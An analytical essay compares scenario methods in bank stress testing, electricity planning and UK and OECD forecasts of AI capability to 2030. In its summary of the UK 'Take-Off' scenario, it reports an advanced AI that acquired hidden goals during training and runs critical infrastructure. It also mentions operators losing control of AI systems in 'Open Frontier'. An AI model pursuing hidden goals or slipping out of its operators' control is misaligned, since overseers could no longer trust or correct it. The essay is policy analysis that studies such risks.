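If a bank knows which recession it will face, it can prepare for that one and neglect the others. Barr describes how some banks did something like this in the late 2010s by buying short-term "macro hedges", contracts that would pay out in a deep recession similar to the one in the Fed's test. For some banks, these contracts cut projected losses by billions of dollars. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession extremely unlikely, but a bank would have had to keep renewing them at prohibitive prices once a real downturn began. The low price in effect reflected a rough probability for the Fed's scenario, and the banks profited from the difference between that low probability and the Fed's decision to treat the recession as certain. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

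In December 2024 bank trade associations sued the Fed, arguing that a test with such consequences was too opaque. The Fed responded by proposing to publish its models and scenarios every year and invite comments. Barr compared this to handing out the exam questions. He expected banks to move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate, and to adjust their balance sheets just for the test. He also warned of a "model monoculture", in which banks rely on the Fed's models, neglect their own risk management and buy the same assets. There is a precedent in the stress tests of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large American mortgage companies, which had become formulaic before 2008 and missed the growing danger.

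In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, another governor, Waller (2025), supported publication because he thought it would make the Fed more accountable, build confidence that the process was fair and bring in useful criticism. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, called the worries about gaming "misplaced or significantly overstated". The hedges are fairly strong evidence against that view, since banks found a way to exploit the test when they knew less about it than they will now. But Waller also has a point, because banks can't contest errors in a model they haven't seen.

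The Fed first addressed the problem of a single scenario by adding more, which Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, announced in 2023. The ABA Banking Journal (2023) quotes him as saying that the official test was no replacement for a bank's own risk management. The Fed later explored stagflation and the collapse of large financial firms outside banking. It kept these extra scenarios out of the capital calculation. That gave banks little reason to game them, but it also meant that a bank that did badly would not automatically have to hold more capital.

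Its second answer came on 30 September 2026, when the Board voted 6–1 to invite comments on scenarios and models every year and to average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The averaging starts in 2028 and should roughly halve the yearly swings in requirements, according to a Brazilian news report (TNOnline, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste*). Banks with large trading books will also face two market shocks each year instead of one, and the more damaging one will count. Barr dissented again. The trade associations later told the court that they were dropping their case (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

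The second market shock makes it a little harder to prepare for only one event. For the recession itself, the reforms mostly address the banks' complaint about secrecy and do little about Barr's. He would prefer to set capital requirements by ordinary regulation and use the stress test, with several scenarios, only to look for weaknesses, though he accepts that requirements would then fit each bank less closely. The two uses of a scenario conflict because people who must obey its result can fairly demand that it be public and stable, while a supervisor looking for surprises needs to be able to change it without notice.

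### Britain's electricity scenarios

National Grid, which used to run Britain's electricity system, published Future Energy Scenarios every year. In a 2014 statement quoted by Wheatcroft and colleagues, its outlook manager Gary Dolphin said, "We do not apply probabilities to any of our scenarios." He added that the true future lay within the range that the scenarios together covered. That is itself a strong claim about likelihood, since it leaves almost no chance of a future outside the range.

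The 2018 scenarios differed in how fast Britain cut its emissions and how far energy production moved from large plants to local ones. Britain met its target of an 80% cut by 2050 in two of the four, "Community Renewables" and "Two Degrees". In "Steady Progression" it made progress but missed the target. The publicly owned National Energy System Operator took over the work in 2024. Its 2025 edition has three pathways to net zero emissions by 2050 and one in which Britain falls behind, so most of the set is now normative. If a net zero pathway were given a low probability, a minister would mainly learn that current policy is too weak to reach it.

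### Choosing by least worst regret

National Grid still had to recommend investments, and it used a rule called least worst regret. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out in a given scenario than the best choice for that scenario. If C(a, s) is the cost of option a in scenario s, then:

Regret(a, s) = C(a, s) − the lowest cost of any option in s

The planner finds the largest regret that each option could cause and picks the option with the smallest one. National Grid applied this rule in its 2015 report on electricity market reform and in planning the transmission network. For the network, it costed possible reinforcements under every scenario each year and recommended which to begin and which to delay.

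Suppose a planner can either build a large new power line or make a small upgrade to an old one, and the three scenarios differ in how quickly offshore wind grows. The costs below are invented, and include construction and payments to wind farms that have to switch off when the lines are full.

| | Slow growth | Medium growth | Fast growth | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of large line (£m) | 500 | 520 | 560 | |
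| Cost of small upgrade (£m) | 300 | 450 | 900 | |
| Regret of large line (£m) | 200 | 70 | 0 | **200** |
| Regret of small upgrade (£m) | 0 | 0 | 340 | **340** |

The small upgrade is cheaper in two of the three scenarios. But if wind grows fast, it costs £340 million more than the large line, while the large line can waste at most £200 million. The planner therefore builds the large line.

National Grid said that one benefit of the rule was that it did not depend on probabilities, provided that the cases covered "a range of credible outcomes". But the choice of which cases count as credible can change the result. If the planner drops fast growth as not credible, the small upgrade has no regret and the rule selects it. If the planner keeps fast growth but gives it a 10% chance, and splits the rest evenly between the other two cases, the small upgrade costs about £88 million less on average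 than the large line, which the rule would still select.

Adding an option can also change the result, even if the planner rejects that option. Suppose that doing nothing would cost £150 million with slow growth, £700 million with medium growth and £1,500 million with fast growth. The planner rejects doing nothing because its worst regret is £940 million. But it is now the cheapest option if growth is slow, which raises the large line's worst regret to £350 million. The small upgrade's worst regret stays at £340 million, so the planner switches to the small upgrade.

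Wheatcroft and colleagues consider the evidence for the rule weak. Its defenders appeal to people's dislike of regret, and the researchers reply that a decision-maker's discomfort is not a sound basis for a decision. They are right to reject that justification, but the rule has practical merit because anyone can check the arithmetic, and a planner who has agreed to the rule beforehand cannot pick whichever scenario favours a pet project. A set of probabilities would offer the same protection if the parties could agree on it beforehand.

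### What AI policy lacks

Each of these exercises serves an institution with a decision to make. The Fed can order a bank to hold more capital, and National Grid had to recommend which lines to build. In AI policy, power is divided among governments, regulators and companies, and a scenario addressed to all of them may leave each waiting for another to act. A government could fix this for a particular decision by naming who will make it.

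A short horizon is even easier to arrange. The Fed looks 13 quarters ahead and repeats the exercise every year, so it can soon replace a poor scenario. Electricity scenarios cover decades, but planners decide each year only whether to start a project now or wait. Wheatcroft and colleagues find short-term scenarios easiest to write when the same decision keeps coming up. An AI regulator could likewise decide every year what to require for the next two or three years.

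AI policy most lacks measured outputs. The Fed's exercise ends with a capital ratio and National Grid's with a cost in pounds, and both use models based on long experience of recessions or power flows. AI policy has no agreed unit for the harm a system might do, and no comparable record for estimating how much a given safeguard would reduce it. This also makes it hard to agree on a decision rule in advance. A government could promise to tighten its requirements once expected harm passed a certain level, but the promise would mean little until the parties agreed how to measure that harm.

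## The UK government's five AI scenarios for 2030

The British government has a set of AI scenarios that any department can use, though it produces nothing as definite as the Fed's capital ratios. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which works for the government's chief scientific adviser, scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on a few factors and describes the rest in words. It wrote its first set quickly in 2023 to inform Britain's AI Safety Summit that November. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) is dated January 2024, but the government didn't publish it until April 2025. A rewritten set, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), replaced it in June 2026.

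### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The 2023 team listed 27 uncertain factors and grouped them into five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and who can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. More than 70 experts contributed. For each uncertainty, the team described two extreme outcomes that it thought plausible for 2030. Capability, for example, ranges from systems that respond to requests while a human oversees them to an early form of AGI that sets its own goals and improves itself.

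Five factors with two values each can be combined in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 ways. GO-Science called the two-value version unrealistically binary but needed it to keep the numbers down, because combinations multiply very fast:

| Factors | Values for each | Combinations | Pairs of values to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 32 | 40 |
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 60 |
| 6 | 5 | 15,625 | 375 |
| 10 | 5 | 9,765,625 | 1,125 |
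| 27 | 2 | 134,217,728 | 1,404 |

The last column shows why morphological analysis is practical. Analysts list the values of every factor, then check whether each pair of values could exist in the same world. If a pair could not, they delete every combination that contains it. In the 2023 exercise, each impossible pair would remove eight of the 32 combinations, although two such pairs may remove some of the same ones. Nobody could read ten million scenarios, but a group could judge 1,125 pairs in a few days.

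Checking factors in pairs can miss a conflict among three. For example, a world with very safe AI, open access and hostile countries is hard to imagine, even though each pair is plausible. Very safe AI might coexist with open access if countries policed AI together, or with hostile countries if two careful companies controlled all AI. Open access and hostile countries can easily coexist.

The 2023 check left 13 combinations. Experts then voted for the five that would make the set "sufficiently diverse and interesting". The team considered likelihood when it threw out the least plausible combinations, but the experts were not voting on likelihood. Experts choosing for diversity will pass over a likely scenario if it resembles one already chosen. Three of the five chosen scenarios scored 4 or 5 for capability, but that does not mean very capable AI had a 60% chance. Wigley and Raper made the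 same mistake when they weighted the SRES emissions scenarios equally.

GO-Science also left out any largely benign future, because it wanted to give policymakers problems to solve. As a result, global cooperation never scores above 3 in the 2023 set. This weakens one of the team's main findings, that stronger international collaboration is a "low regret" step because it would help in every scenario. It probably would help, but the team could hardly have found otherwise when cooperation was poor or middling in every scenario. The team also used "low regret" loosely, because it did not compare the costs of different options in each scenario, whereas National Grid did.

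### The 2026 scenarios

For the new set, GO-Science kept the old method in outline and rewrote the evidence and the stories. It describes no new consistency check or vote. It did make labour displacement a sixth critical uncertainty, because people can use AI heavily without losing their jobs to it. It also sorted the five scenarios into three trajectories for AI capability, according to whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. (The OECD has four trajectories for the same year.)

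Progress slows in **Slow Burn** and **Open Frontier**. In both, AI writes nearly all code and handles well-defined jobs as well as a competent assistant, but skilled people remain better at open-ended work. In Slow Burn, public opposition, legal liability and doubts about reliability limit how much freedom organisations give AI, and AI displaces few workers. In Open Frontier, anyone can download models nearly as good as the best. This spreads the economic gains more widely but helps criminals and hostile states, and operators sometimes lose control of their systems.

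AI progress continues in **Augmented Growth** and **Transformation Economy**. In both, AI matches the average human at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly the whole market, employers automate quickly, and only half of the workers they replace find new jobs.

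In **Take-Off**, AI research becomes automated, and by 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at almost all cognitive tasks. The US government and leading US companies jointly control access, and China is close behind. The most advanced system acquired hidden goals during training, and it runs critical infrastructure because the race has led people to dismiss warnings.

Half of displaced workers stay jobless in both Take-Off and Transformation Economy, but Britain's economy grows rapidly in Take-Off and struggles in Transformation Economy. The difference comes largely from GO-Science's assumptions about spending. In Transformation Economy, workers who have lost jobs or wages buy less, and much of the profit goes abroad. In Take-Off, an investment boom and spending by the rich make up for the lost wages. These assumptions may matter as much to the Treasury as AI capability does, and an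 official comparing the scores could easily miss them.

### What three years changed

The table below shows the scores from both sets, with each 2026 scenario next to its closest predecessor. Where there are two numbers, the 2023 score comes first.

| 2026 scenario (2023 predecessor) | Capability | Access | Safety or security | Use or adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
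| Slow Burn (AI Disappoints) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 1 | 3 → 3 |
| Open Frontier (AI "Wild West") | 3 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 3 | 2 → 2 |
| Augmented Growth (new) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy (AI Disrupts the Workforce) | 4 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 4 | 1 → 1 |
| Take-Off (Advanced AI on a Knife Edge) | 5 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 5 | 2 → 1 |

(GO-Science gives Slow Burn's access score as 3 in the story and 2 in the annex that explains the changes.)

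GO-Science added Augmented Growth to balance the risks with more opportunities. It replaced Unpredictable Advanced AI, in which volunteers release powerful but unreliable open-source systems. Take-Off's security score fell from 4 to 1, mostly because it absorbed that scenario's themes. In the 2023 version of Take-Off, the most advanced system had passed every agreed safety check, though people worried that the checks were inadequate. Even so, some of the experts consulted found such outcomes implausible by 2030, while others thought them plausible enough to plan for. The new version is much darker, and GO-Science does not say how far its experts agreed on it.

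The capability scores in the 2023 and 2026 sets are not comparable. The most advanced system in the 2023 set could work on one task for days or weeks, and its scenario scored 5. In the 2026 set, AI that completes tasks of a month or longer scores 3, and even a score of 1 means AI substantially more capable than the systems of that year. Open Frontier's drop from 3 to 1 therefore means that a similar scenario now requires progress to slow down, not that its AI is weaker.

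In 2023 the team thought it plausible that AI would still be limited to "call and response" in 2030. By 2026 GO-Science was describing autonomous agents that plan and carry out long tasks. These agents ruled out the lower of the team's two extremes for capability less than halfway to the end date. Including that extreme may still have been sensible, since an unlikely future can deserve a scenario. But the team gave it no probability, so nobody can tell whether the team was badly surprised or had always thought AI was unlikely to stay so limited.

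Each 2023 scenario also had "turning points" set in 2025, which can be checked. In AI Disappoints, investors abandoned AI and caused a brief financial crisis. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, a conflict cut off supplies of advanced chips. Neither happened. Outside funding for AI companies rose by more than 200% in 2025, according to figures that GO-Science cites. The new scenarios include both events at later dates. A market correction comes in 2028 in both slow scenarios, and a conflict restricts computing power after 2028 in Open Frontier. Unlike forecasters, scenario writers don't have to explain why they postponed a crash by three years, so readers have little idea how seriously to take a crash in 2028.

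### Why GO-Science gives no likelihoods

GO-Science says that estimating the likelihood of each scenario is outside the scope of its report. It explains that scenarios are for deep uncertainty, which cannot be resolved "by collecting more data or calculating probabilities".

Three more years of data narrowed the uncertainty about AI enough for GO-Science to drop the bottom of its capability scale, though they did not resolve it. The scales also depend on judgements of likelihood. GO-Science describes Slow Burn's adoption score of 1 as the lowest plausible level that could be expected by 2030, which implies that it judged anything lower too unlikely to include.

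A better reason for not giving the scenarios probabilities is that GO-Science expects the real future to mix elements of all five, or to move from one to another. If so, nobody could say in 2031 whether Slow Burn had happened, and a probability for it would mean very little. The three capability trajectories, however, are mutually exclusive, because progress cannot both slow down and take off over the same period. Experts could put rough probabilities on them, much as researchers have asked experts to rate other AI scenarios.

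They would first need to agree on where one trajectory ends and the next begins. GO-Science cites measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. In METR's measurements, the longest software tasks that leading systems completed about half the time were roughly 4 minutes long in March 2024 and 12 hours long in February 2026, a doubling about every three months. Elsewhere in the same report, GO-Science gives a doubling time of about seven months. The task length would reach a working month, about 160 hours, in early 2027 at the faster rate and in spring 2028 at the slower one.

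In the "continued progress" trajectory, AI completes tasks of a month or longer by 2030. Both doubling times suggest that progress would have slowed if the 50% task horizon reached one month only in 2030. GO-Science rightly warns that METR's tests cover a narrow kind of work at partial reliability, and says that its trajectories are not an extrapolation from any one benchmark. But it offers no other way to distinguish continued progress from slowed progress.

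### Forecasts in the findings

GO-Science returns to the language of likelihood in its findings from all five scenarios. It says that AI systems "will likely operate even more autonomously" by 2030, that the market for the most advanced AI is "expected to remain highly concentrated", and that AI is expected to become the main source of Britain's productivity growth. GO-Science says these themes recur in most or all of the scenarios and should not be read as predictions.

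A statement about what is expected by 2030 is still a forecast, if a vague one, and readers will treat it as one. For example, *AI and 2030*, an article in Financial Express, said that a few large technology companies were "likely" to go on dominating the market, which is a fair reading of the original.

A finding common to all five scenarios deserves some weight because it holds under several different sets of assumptions. But it may be common only because the writers put the same assumption into every scenario. The 2023 team did this openly, listing several developments it considered fairly certain, such as more capable models and continued dominance by a few companies, and treating them as background to all five.

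The finding about market concentration doesn't hold in all five scenarios. In Open Frontier, many companies and countries compete to build the most advanced AI. Anyone who expects the market to stay highly concentrated must think this competition is less likely than not. Slow Burn, in which AI gives the economy only a minimal lift, is similarly hard to reconcile with the finding on productivity. GO-Science has therefore implied something about the relative likelihood of its scenarios, but readers have to compare the findings with the scenarios to discover it. It would have been more helpful to say openly that Open Frontier was included despite being unlikely, and roughly how unlikely.

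### A fixed year and late divergence

Both sets of GO-Science scenarios end in 2030, which was seven years away when GO-Science wrote the first set and is four years away in the second. The Fed, by contrast, moves its horizon forward with every test. If GO-Science kept 2030 for another edition in 2028, officials would be looking only two years ahead.

The shorter horizon is closer to the period in which a minister can act, but many of the main events in the 2026 scenarios come near the end. Progress in the two slow scenarios slows after 2028, and the large, sudden job losses in Transformation Economy and Take-Off begin in 2029, so until about 2028 an official might have trouble telling which scenario Britain was in.

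This makes it hard to plan any policy that takes time to prepare. If a national retraining scheme took two years to set up, a government preparing for job losses in 2029 would have to start in 2027, before the scenarios have clearly diverged. It would have to either choose a scheme that would be worth its cost in all five futures or judge how likely the job losses are. GO-Science tells officials to ask what they would need to measure to know which future was approaching, but leaves them to choose the indicators.

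Each scenario ends with a short outlook to 2040, which GO-Science describes as much more uncertain. After Augmented Growth, the economy could expand by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year, which is one of the few figures for economic growth in the set. The other outlooks are mostly conditional forecasts in words. In Slow Burn, for example, growth will likely increase if organisations overcome the obstacles to using AI.

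### World events without a British response

Both sets describe events across the world and then their effects on Britain. This order suits a country that will have to live with many decisions made elsewhere. In Transformation Economy, American companies make most of the profits from AI, and the British government collects less income tax while paying more in benefits. In Take-Off, Britain and its close allies get limited access to the best systems several months after the US government does.

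GO-Science leaves new British government policy out of its scenarios so that officials can add their own policies to each one and ask what would change. The SRES team did the same with climate policy. GO-Science's scenarios therefore assume that the government does nothing new, though in its first report GO-Science called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. Ministers should not ignore a grim scenario just because they can be expected to prevent it, and the same applies to the high emissions pathways.

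GO-Science does not follow this rule completely. In Augmented Growth, America's allies, including the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, have agreed on shared safety standards for the most capable AI. Britain is a Five Eyes member, so an official who wanted to test whether it should join such an agreement would find that it had already joined. AI has also transformed public services in this scenario, which is hard to imagine in Britain without many government decisions.

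The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, instead wrote policy choices into the five scenarios it published in July 2025, which have ten endings between them. Readers can see a decision and its consequences together, which is easier to grasp than an instruction to imagine a decision. But the centre has already decided how well each policy works, so the scenarios are less useful to readers who doubt its judgement or have another policy in mind.

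Including policy also brings back the problem of multiplying combinations. Ten endings is an average of two per scenario. Adding one two-option decision to every scenario would make 20 endings, and adding another would make 40. Leaving policy out keeps the set small and lets each department add only the decisions it faces.

### From a broad set to one department's plans

GO-Science calls its new scenarios "deliberately broad" and asks departments to write more specific versions for their own areas. It suggests three exercises, in which officials work backwards from a future they want to the steps that would lead there, test an existing policy against all five scenarios, or ask how an unexpected shock would upset their plans. GO-Science describes the last exercise as preparation for "low probability, high impact events", so officials need at least a rough idea of which events are improbable.

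The 2023 scenarios offered more direct advice than the 2026 ones. Each came with a list of near-term policy implications. If AI might become deeply embedded in the economy, developers should design ways to recall or contain a dangerous system well before anyone needs them. If powerful open-source models might appear, laws may have to cover anyone who develops or uses them, not just the original creators. A minister could act on these recommendations even if some details of the scenario turned out to be wrong. The 2026 scenarios have no such lists, so departments have to work out more of the implications themselves.

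GO-Science says that departments across government have used the scenarios to stress-test policies. In its one worked example, the Department of Health and Social Care wanted to know how its plans would fare as AI spread through hospitals and care services. The department kept most of the GO-Science factors but defined them more narrowly. "Global cooperation", for instance, became partly a question of whether Britain builds its own AI or buys it from abroad. Officials extended each scenario further into the future and compared the effects on patients, staff and equality of access. They then interviewed clinicians, regulators, AI specialists and others, and revised the scenarios in response.

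The department used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It assumed that AI would be highly capable, reasoning that the main question for health and care was how Britain would use and govern it. This is a sensible way to look for strain on the system, because Slow Burn would disrupt hospitals much less. But leaving out the slow scenarios amounts to assuming that they won't happen, or that plans made for the other three would do no harm if they did.

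The second assumption is doubtful for expensive policies. If the department cut the number of radiologists in training because it expected AI to read most scans by 2030, the policy might do well in all three chosen scenarios. But in Slow Burn, where public opposition discourages some uses of AI in healthcare, it could leave hospitals short of radiologists for years, and the department's test would have missed this risk. The published account describes how the department adapted the scenarios, but doesn't name any policy that the department changed as a result.

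## The OECD's four AI trajectories to 2030

In February 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, published scenarios for the same year as the British ones, but with a much narrower scope. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) ask only how capable the most advanced AI will be, and mostly leave aside who controls it and what it does to jobs. Their working paper does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members.

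In **Progress Stalls**, the best AI of 2030 closely resembles that of 2025. It quickly does jobs that would take a person hours, but it still makes things up and needs detailed prompting and checking. In **Progress Slows**, AI is a useful assistant that can finish well-defined computer tasks that take hours or days, while people set the tasks and review important decisions. In **Progress Continues**, AI can do many professional tasks that take a person about a month, if the work is entirely digital. In **Progress Accelerates**, AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive work and can pursue broad goals with as much autonomy as a person, though robots still mostly lag behind human workers.

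### Nine scores and eight variants

The team scored each trajectory on the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, nine scales that run from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human-level. Researchers in AI, psychology and other fields developed the scales, which are still a trial version. The researchers rated the best AI of late 2024 at 2 or 3 on every scale.

| Indicator | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
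|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

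(Metacognition here means checking one's own reasoning and knowing how far to trust it.)

The scores for 2030 are hypothetical, and each level covers a wide range of ability. AI reached gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad during 2025, but the team kept the late-2024 scores unchanged as its baseline for 2025.

The four main trajectories assume that different abilities keep improving at roughly their present relative speeds, and the eight variants drop that assumption. If progress stalls, AI might still become a better narrow tool for coding and mathematics, or a simple agent that monitors its own work. If progress slows, robots might perform better than expected, or AI's social skills might be worse than expected. If progress continues, AI might still have poor memory, or be confined to digital work. The last two variants extend Progress Accelerates to AGI, which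 scores 5 on every scale, and to superintelligence, which scores above 5 on all but the two physical scales.

For some users, a variant matters more than the trajectory it belongs to. In the variant with better robots, progress slows but both physical scores reach 3, the same as in Progress Continues. A ministry planning for care homes might reasonably treat these two scenarios as equivalent.

### How the OECD team made the scenarios

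Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the research literature, interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, and used standard foresight methods such as mapping the forces that drive a trend. They asked the specialists what the best AI would reliably achieve by 2030 and what it would still be unable to do. A larger OECD expert group then reviewed the drafts. Hobbs and colleagues also extended past trends in AI performance to make the scenarios more concrete, but treated these projections as one input among many.

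Most of the uncertainty comes from a few technical questions. Developers have improved AI by training larger models on more data, and more recently by rewarding models for step-by-step reasoning that reaches a correct answer. The second method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and nobody knows how far the gains will carry over to other work. AI also learns little from everyday use. Computing power looks like less of an obstacle before 2030, since one estimate is that training runs 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's could be possible.

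The Progress Accelerates scenario depends partly on AI speeding up AI research, and the evidence on that was mixed. Trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company found that coding assistants helped developers finish 26% more tasks in the same time. Another trial found that AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20%, although the developers thought they were working faster.

Each trajectory also has a historical precedent. Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster after about 1960, and antibiotic discovery slowed after its golden era. The power of computer chips doubled about every two years for five decades, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell at an increasing rate. These examples show that technologies can follow any of the four paths, but they don't show how often each path occurs, because the team chose one example for each scenario.

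### The International AI Safety Report

The second *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, brought the scenarios to a wider audience. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) worked with the OECD and included all four trajectories in their section on capabilities by 2030. They kept the stories and historical precedents but left out the scores and variants.

The two publications should not count as independent support for the scenarios. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the safety report, was one of the nine specialists interviewed for the OECD paper, and six of the others were senior advisers to his report.

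Bengio and colleagues find little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely, but they report some numerical forecasts. In a pilot study, AI forecasting specialists gave a median 20% chance that progress in the next few years would compress six years of advances into two. Superforecasters gave it 8%. The forecasters' estimate was 18% if AI came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects. That conditional forecast is a rough guide to how likely something like Progress Continues is to turn into Progress Accelerates. The OECD paper gives no comparable figure.

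### What "cannot discount" implies

The OECD team assigned no probabilities to its scenarios because it thought the future of AI too uncertain. It did conclude that the evidence was "insufficient to discount any of the scenarios". Discounting a scenario normally means treating it as too unlikely to plan for, so the conclusion implies a minimum probability for each scenario, but the team does not say what that minimum is.

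Even an unstated lower bound on the trajectories' probabilities limits how likely any one of them can be. If every trajectory has a probability of at least f and only one of the four can come true by 2030, none can have a probability above 1 − 3f. That limit is 85% if f is 5%, and 70% if f is 10%. In the second case, a government that accepts the OECD's conclusion can't also be 80% sure that progress will continue.

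Which preparations are worthwhile also depends on the value of f. For example, a government might be able to spend £50 million on preparations that would prevent £5 billion of harm if superintelligence arrived by 2030. The spending is worth it, on average, if the chance of superintelligence by then is above 1%. An official who takes "cannot discount" to mean at least 2% will spend the money, but one who takes it to mean only "more than zero" can't tell from the phrase whether to spend it.

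Hobbs and colleagues apply the same conclusion to the variants, which makes the bound harder to interpret. Superintelligence is only one version of Progress Accelerates, so it is probably much less likely than that trajectory as a whole, but they call both plausible.

The paper does contain a rough ranking. The specialists' expectations for 2030 fitted Progress Slows and Progress Continues. Some also thought a stall plausible, some thought superintelligence plausible, and others doubted that AI would match people even within decades. In its case against Progress Stalls, the team says that further algorithmic advances are "likely" and that larger models are likely to bring at least some improvement, which is close to saying that a stall is unlikely. The team could have told policymakers that the two middle trajectories seemed likelier than the outer two, and warned them that this was the view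 of nine people who had little confidence in their predictions.

GO-Science went further four months later and included no trajectory for a stall.

Hobbs and colleagues also point out that their scenarios do not cover every possibility. For example, AI might advance quickly until 2027 and then plateau. This is a fair objection to giving each scenario a probability, but not to forecasting what AI will be able to do by a given date. Experts could estimate the chance that AI will complete week-long software tasks by mid-2030, whatever path it takes, and anyone could score their estimates afterwards.

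### Time measured by the length of a task

All four scenarios describe AI in mid-2030 and give almost no dated events before then, so an official in 2027 could not use the stories to tell which trajectory AI was on. The team's task horizons for seven kinds of work are more helpful. A task horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a skilled human, that AI completes at a stated success rate.

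The seven starting points come from METR and vary widely. At a 50% success rate, AI could complete 137-minute software tasks, and this length was doubling about every seven months. For tasks that involve using a computer by sight, the length was under two minutes and was doubling every four months. Self-driving cars could go about an hour and a half without human help, and this time was doubling every 20 months.

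The team then applied a different rule to each trajectory. The table below shows the results for software, the field with the best data. The last column applies the same rules to the team's 80% starting point, 26 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. That calculation covers 56 months, the period that best reproduces the team's 50% figures.

| Trajectory | Assumed doubling time | 50% task horizon in mid-2030 | 80% task horizon in mid-2030 (calculated) |
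|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours | 52 minutes |
| Slows | 7 months at first; each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | about 11 hours |
| Continues | 7 months throughout | 24 days | about 4.6 days |
| Accelerates | 7 months at first; each doubling takes 10% less time | over 1 month | over 1 month |

These are 24-hour days, so a task of 24 days is about 580 hours of work, or more than three months in an ordinary job. The OECD's month is 730 hours, compared with about 160 in a working month. The team stops its projections at one month because it thinks the measure isn't useful for longer tasks.

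Small changes to the rules move the dates a long way. The team calls its 10% speed-up "relatively arbitrary" and tries others. Progress Accelerates would arrive in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time than the one before, in 2034 if it took 3% less, and in 2037 if the doubling time stayed the same. The first date is so early because shrinking doubling times add up to a finite total. If the first doubling takes seven months and each one after it takes 30% less, then infinitely many doublings take only 7 ÷ 0.3, or about 23 months. At 10% the total is 70 months. Nothing real can double infinitely often, so a rule like this must fail at some point, and the only question is when. (The AI Futures Project also allows for accelerating doublings in the timeline model behind *AI 2027*.)

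The team does not say how long a task AI must be able to complete for Progress Accelerates to have arrived. The task must be far longer than a month, because with a constant doubling time of seven months, the 80% task horizon would reach one month in early 2032, five years before the team's date for the scenario.

The doubling time matters just as much when it is constant. Reports in May 2026 put the longest 80% task horizon for software at about 3.1 hours. If it keeps doubling every d months, then 55 months later, at the end of 2030, it will be:

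3.1 hours × 2^(55/d)

Doubling every seven months gives roughly 700 hours, or more than four months of full-time work. Doubling every four months gives over 40,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work. The faster rate is plausible, since *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% task horizon.

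This is arithmetic rather than a forecast. METR (2026) warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A horizon of 3.1 hours would pass 16 hours in fewer than three doublings, but the faster calculation assumes almost fourteen.

### Results since October 2025

Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025, and AI has since moved ahead of all four of their curves for software. In spring 2026, METR put the 50% task horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, while in Progress Stalls the 50% horizon never gets much past four hours. The model's 80% horizon was 3.1 hours, more than three times the maximum in Progress Stalls. Even in Progress Accelerates, the 80% horizon does not reach 3.1 hours until spring 2027.

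Part of the jump comes from a change in the tests. METR revised them in January 2026, which raised GPT-5's 50% task horizon from 137 minutes to 214. Reducing the 3.1 hours by the same proportion gives about two hours, still more than double the stalled level.

Mathematics has moved even faster. In a Forecasting Research Institute study that Bengio and colleagues cite, experts gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 75% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a test made up of unpublished problems, by 2030. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the test's hardest tier, as the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

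These two results rule out Progress Stalls as written, with a plateau soon after 2025 at about that year's level, at least for software and mathematics. They also conflict with the variant in which AI improves only as a narrow tool, because AI in that variant can't string tasks together over long periods. Progress could still plateau in 2027, but AI would then be far more capable than the scenario describes. Progress in robotics and social skills may have stalled, since neither result measures it.

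Recent evidence fits the Progress Slows scenario poorly. For the 80% task horizon to be only about 11 hours in mid-2030, it would have to double fewer than twice in the four years after May 2026, after doubling almost three times in under a year. Such a sharp slowdown could still happen if investors lost confidence or a key technique stopped working. The scenario also has AI reaching researcher-level reasoning in mathematics by 2030, and the FrontierMath result suggests that AI is already close.

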